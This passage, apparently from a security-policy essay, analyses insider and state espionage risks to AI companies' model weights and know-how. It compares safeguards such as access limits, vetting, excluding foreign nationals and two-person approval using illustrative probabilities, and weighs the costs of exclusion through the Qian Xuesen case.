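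Insiders can still defeat these protections. An employee with access might copy the weights for money, out of conviction or under pressure, or might help outside hackers get in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI and security, who rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill and resources. The experts were judging whether attackers could steal know-how, so their ratings do not measure how often insiders steal weights.

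A state can also place its own person in a job. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing of applicants with false identities, and North Korea has used stolen American identities to get its computer workers remote jobs at American companies. A placed applicant is already an agent on the first day, as Klaus Fuchs was when he reached America, so no officer has to find and persuade an insider. But the intelligence service must produce someone good enough for a frontier company to hire and then trust with its weights. Günter Guillaume needed more than a decade to get close to the West German chancellor. A company that excluded foreign nationals could still hire an impostor with an American identity.

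Know-how is much harder to contain because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are very valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A thief still needs engineers and chips to use an idea, but can apply it to many later models.

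Measures that protect weights may therefore do little to protect know-how. A recorder in a conference room, like the one in the OpenAI case, would capture plans and research ideas without access to a server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe restrictions on researchers' travel and communication at the highest levels of protection for know-how. These would disrupt work far more than limiting access to the weights to a few people.

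### The chance of at least one theft

When one theft is enough, the chance of at least one theft matters more than the average number of thefts. The following examples use invented numbers because nobody knows the real rates for AI companies.

Suppose that each person with access decides to steal the weights with probability q in a given year, independently of everyone else. With n people, the chance of at least one theft is:

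1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person with access has a 0.05% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, a company that gives 1,000 people access has a 39% chance of a theft that year. With 50 people, the chance is 2.5%. This calculation fits people who find their own buyers or volunteer to a foreign government, since no foreign officer has to choose them first.

The number of people with access matters less if a foreign intelligence service can approach only a few of them. Suppose it makes 20 approaches a year, each to a different person and each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, whether 50 or 1,000 people have access. Cutting access lowers this risk only if fewer than 20 people still have it.

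| Source of risk | 1,000 people with access | 50 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who decide to steal on their own | 39% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| A service that can make 20 approaches | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Both together | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Now suppose foreign nationals agree 1.5% of the time and other people 0.5%, and the service tries foreign nationals first, as in the recruitment model at the start. If at least 20 foreign nationals have access, the chance of a successful recruitment is 26%. If the company replaces half of 400 foreign nationals with citizens, the risk is still 26%, because the service can still make all 20 approaches to the 200 who remain. If the company replaces them all, the risk falls to 9.5%.

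That large fall depends on the remaining citizens being unlikely to agree. If 20 of them were naturalised engineers who each had a 1.5% chance of agreeing, and the service could identify them, the risk would return to 26%. Xu's group picked naturalised citizens for its background checks, so it is realistic to assume the service could find such people, but the 1.5% figure is a guess.

Small yearly risks also build up. At 2.5% a year, a company has about a 12% chance of at least one theft over five years, and at 18% a year, the chance is about 63%.

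### When a service concentrates on one company

An intelligence service can concentrate on its most valuable target even if it has few good officers. Frontier model weights might be that target, in which case a shortage of officers would protect paint companies and aircraft makers more than it would protect AI companies.

Saudi Arabia's operation at Twitter shows that a state can recruit more than one insider at the same company in a short time. The Saudi government wanted information about its critics, and the Justice Department alleged that Saudi officials and an intermediary persuaded two employees to use their access to private user data between November 2014 and May 2015. One, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi national, and the other, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen (*Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia*). A jury later convicted Abouammo, who had managed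 media partnerships in the Middle East (Justice Department, *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*).

AI companies now seem to attract similar attention. Constantin quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence company, as saying that foreign states target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider sells advice about such threats, so it has an interest in the claim, but the companies' hiring of counterintelligence staff suggests that they believe it.

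A company's risk could rise sharply if a service concentrated its approaches there. Suppose a service can make 200 approaches a year and normally divides them equally among ten companies, so that each faces the 18% risk calculated above. If the service directs all 200 at one company where at least 200 people have access, the risk there rises to 87%. Better officers would also raise the risk. With only 20 approaches but a success rate of 3% instead of 1%, it would be 46%.

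When a service concentrates its approaches, keeping the list of people it can target short lowers the risk again. A service with 200 approaches can try each of 50 people once, which gives a 39% risk at a 1% success rate. With 20 people on the list, the risk is 18%. The number of foreign nationals also matters again, because the service has enough approaches to try everyone.

| People with access | Risk if the service approaches all 50 |
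|---|---|
| 20 foreign nationals and 30 citizens | 36% |
| 10 foreign nationals and 40 citizens | 30% |
| 50 citizens | 22% |

So the objection is right about the most important targets. The capacity hypothesis gives a company with a short access list little reason to relax or to think that each additional foreign national is harmless. The hypothesis is more useful for a large workforce, where most people will never hear from a foreign officer. Even on the short list in this example, removing every foreign national leaves more than half of the risk.

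Intelligence services have often failed to concentrate their effort on the most valuable targets as well as this calculation assumes. The atomic bomb was a Soviet priority, yet the KGB relied on one overworked courier to meet Fuchs and lost contact with him for six months. Xu and two other Chinese officers spent time on Ji Chaoqun, a student with no access to anything secret. Officers may not know who has access to the weights, and the best officer to handle a physicist in London may be useless with an engineer in San Francisco.

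Approaching many people at one company is also dangerous for the service. If each person approached had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64% after 20 approaches and 92% after 50. A report might come too late to stop an insider who had already agreed to help, but the company would still know to look for one. The FBI might also use the person who reported the approach to mislead the service, much as it used the GE Aviation engineer after he agreed to cooperate.

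### Comparing the safeguards

The next example compares the main safeguards. A company starts with 400 foreign nationals and 600 citizens who can copy its weights. An intelligence service makes 20 approaches a year, beginning with the foreign nationals. Foreign nationals agree 1.5% of the time and citizens 0.5%. Each insider also has a 0.05% chance of deciding to steal without being approached.

| Policy | Yearly chance of theft | Effect on staff |
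|---|---|---|
| No change | 55% | None |
| Replace 200 foreign nationals with citizens | 55% | 200 people lose access |
| Replace all 400 foreign nationals with citizens | 45% | 400 people lose access |
| Cut the list to 50, including 20 foreign nationals | 28% | 950 people lose access to the weights but can keep their jobs |
| Cut the list to 50 and vet them, halving every rate | 15% | 50 people undergo close vetting |
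| Cut the list to 50, all citizens | 12% | No foreign national can copy the weights |
| Cut the list to 50, with 20 foreign nationals, and require two people to approve any copy | 4% | 50 people need a colleague's approval |

Reducing the number of people who can access the weights lowers the risk more than replacing every foreign national who has access. It works against thieves of any nationality, and most people who lose access may hardly notice if they can still use the model through an ordinary interface. But engineers who train models or keep the servers running need to work directly with the weights, and an emergency at night is harder to fix when only a few people can get in.

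Once the list is short, excluding foreign nationals lowers the risk from 28% to 12%, slightly further than vetting does in this example. But the comparison depends on invented rates. If vetting removed three-quarters of the risk from each person, it would do better than exclusion. Exclusion would achieve nothing if foreign nationals agreed to spy no more often than citizens. No published study shows which of these assumptions is closer to the truth for AI companies.

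Two-person approval works so well here because a lone thief now needs someone else's approval. The 4% is the chance that at least two of the 50 are willing to steal, and it pessimistically assumes that they know about each other and can approve each other's requests. Honest colleagues may also approve requests without looking. If an honest colleague approved one improper request in ten, and a lone thief tried once, the total risk would rise from 4% to about 6.5%.

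The calculation also treats insiders as independent, but often they are not. John Walker brought in his best friend, and Marta Velázquez recruited Ana Montes. An intelligence service with one agent at an AI company could ask that agent to suggest a second. Companies can make this harder by choosing the approver at random from a different team. They also need to apply the approval rule to the administrators who can change it, since otherwise one of them could switch it off.

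Two-person approval does not stop an engineer from describing a training method to a friend or taking the knowledge to a new job. The other safeguards in the table do not stop this either, except by removing people who would have talked. A company worried mainly about know-how would need to divide its research among separate teams, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, and accept that its researchers would learn less from one another.

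### What exclusion can cost

Qian Xuesen is the best-known example of what a country can lose by driving out a foreign scientist. He came from China to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and worked on American rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The next year the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he had been a Communist in the 1930s. He denied it, and nobody ever charged him with spying.

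Qian then tried to leave for China. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and kept him in the country for five years, partly because of what he knew. In 1955 they let him go while the United States was negotiating for the return of Americans held in China. He later led the Chinese missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the Navy, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

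Kimball was probably right that America lost more than it protected, but Qian's case does not show how much harm other exclusions would do, because few engineers could lead a national missile programme. China also had Soviet help with missiles in the late 1950s and might have built them without Qian, though probably more slowly. Before 1950 he had already thought about returning to China, so he might have left anyway.

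Qian's case is evidence against careless vetting as much as against exclusion by nationality. The government trusted him with military secrets while he was a Chinese citizen, then turned against him because of his alleged friends and politics. A company that judged employees by their contacts could make the same mistake. It would be less likely to if it told employees what it suspected and let them respond, but it could not do this if the government's recommendation were secret.

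The risk of driving people away is greater when another country is ready to hire them. China recruits foreign-trained scientists through programmes such as Qiming, and Just Security argues that barring foreign staff would push the best researchers to China. It is unclear how many would go there. Some would move to Britain or Canada, others would take jobs at American companies with less secret work, and many would stay if they lost access only to the weights. The loss of staff would be much greater under a rule like the June letter, which stopped foreign employees from using the models at all, which made their jobs hard to do.

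Researchers who leave a company can take valuable knowledge with them without stealing anything. The law lets them use their general skills in a new job, and many of the most important ideas in AI are easy to remember. A company that pushed out a leading Chinese researcher to protect its weights might keep the weights but still give a Chinese competitor years of its experience.
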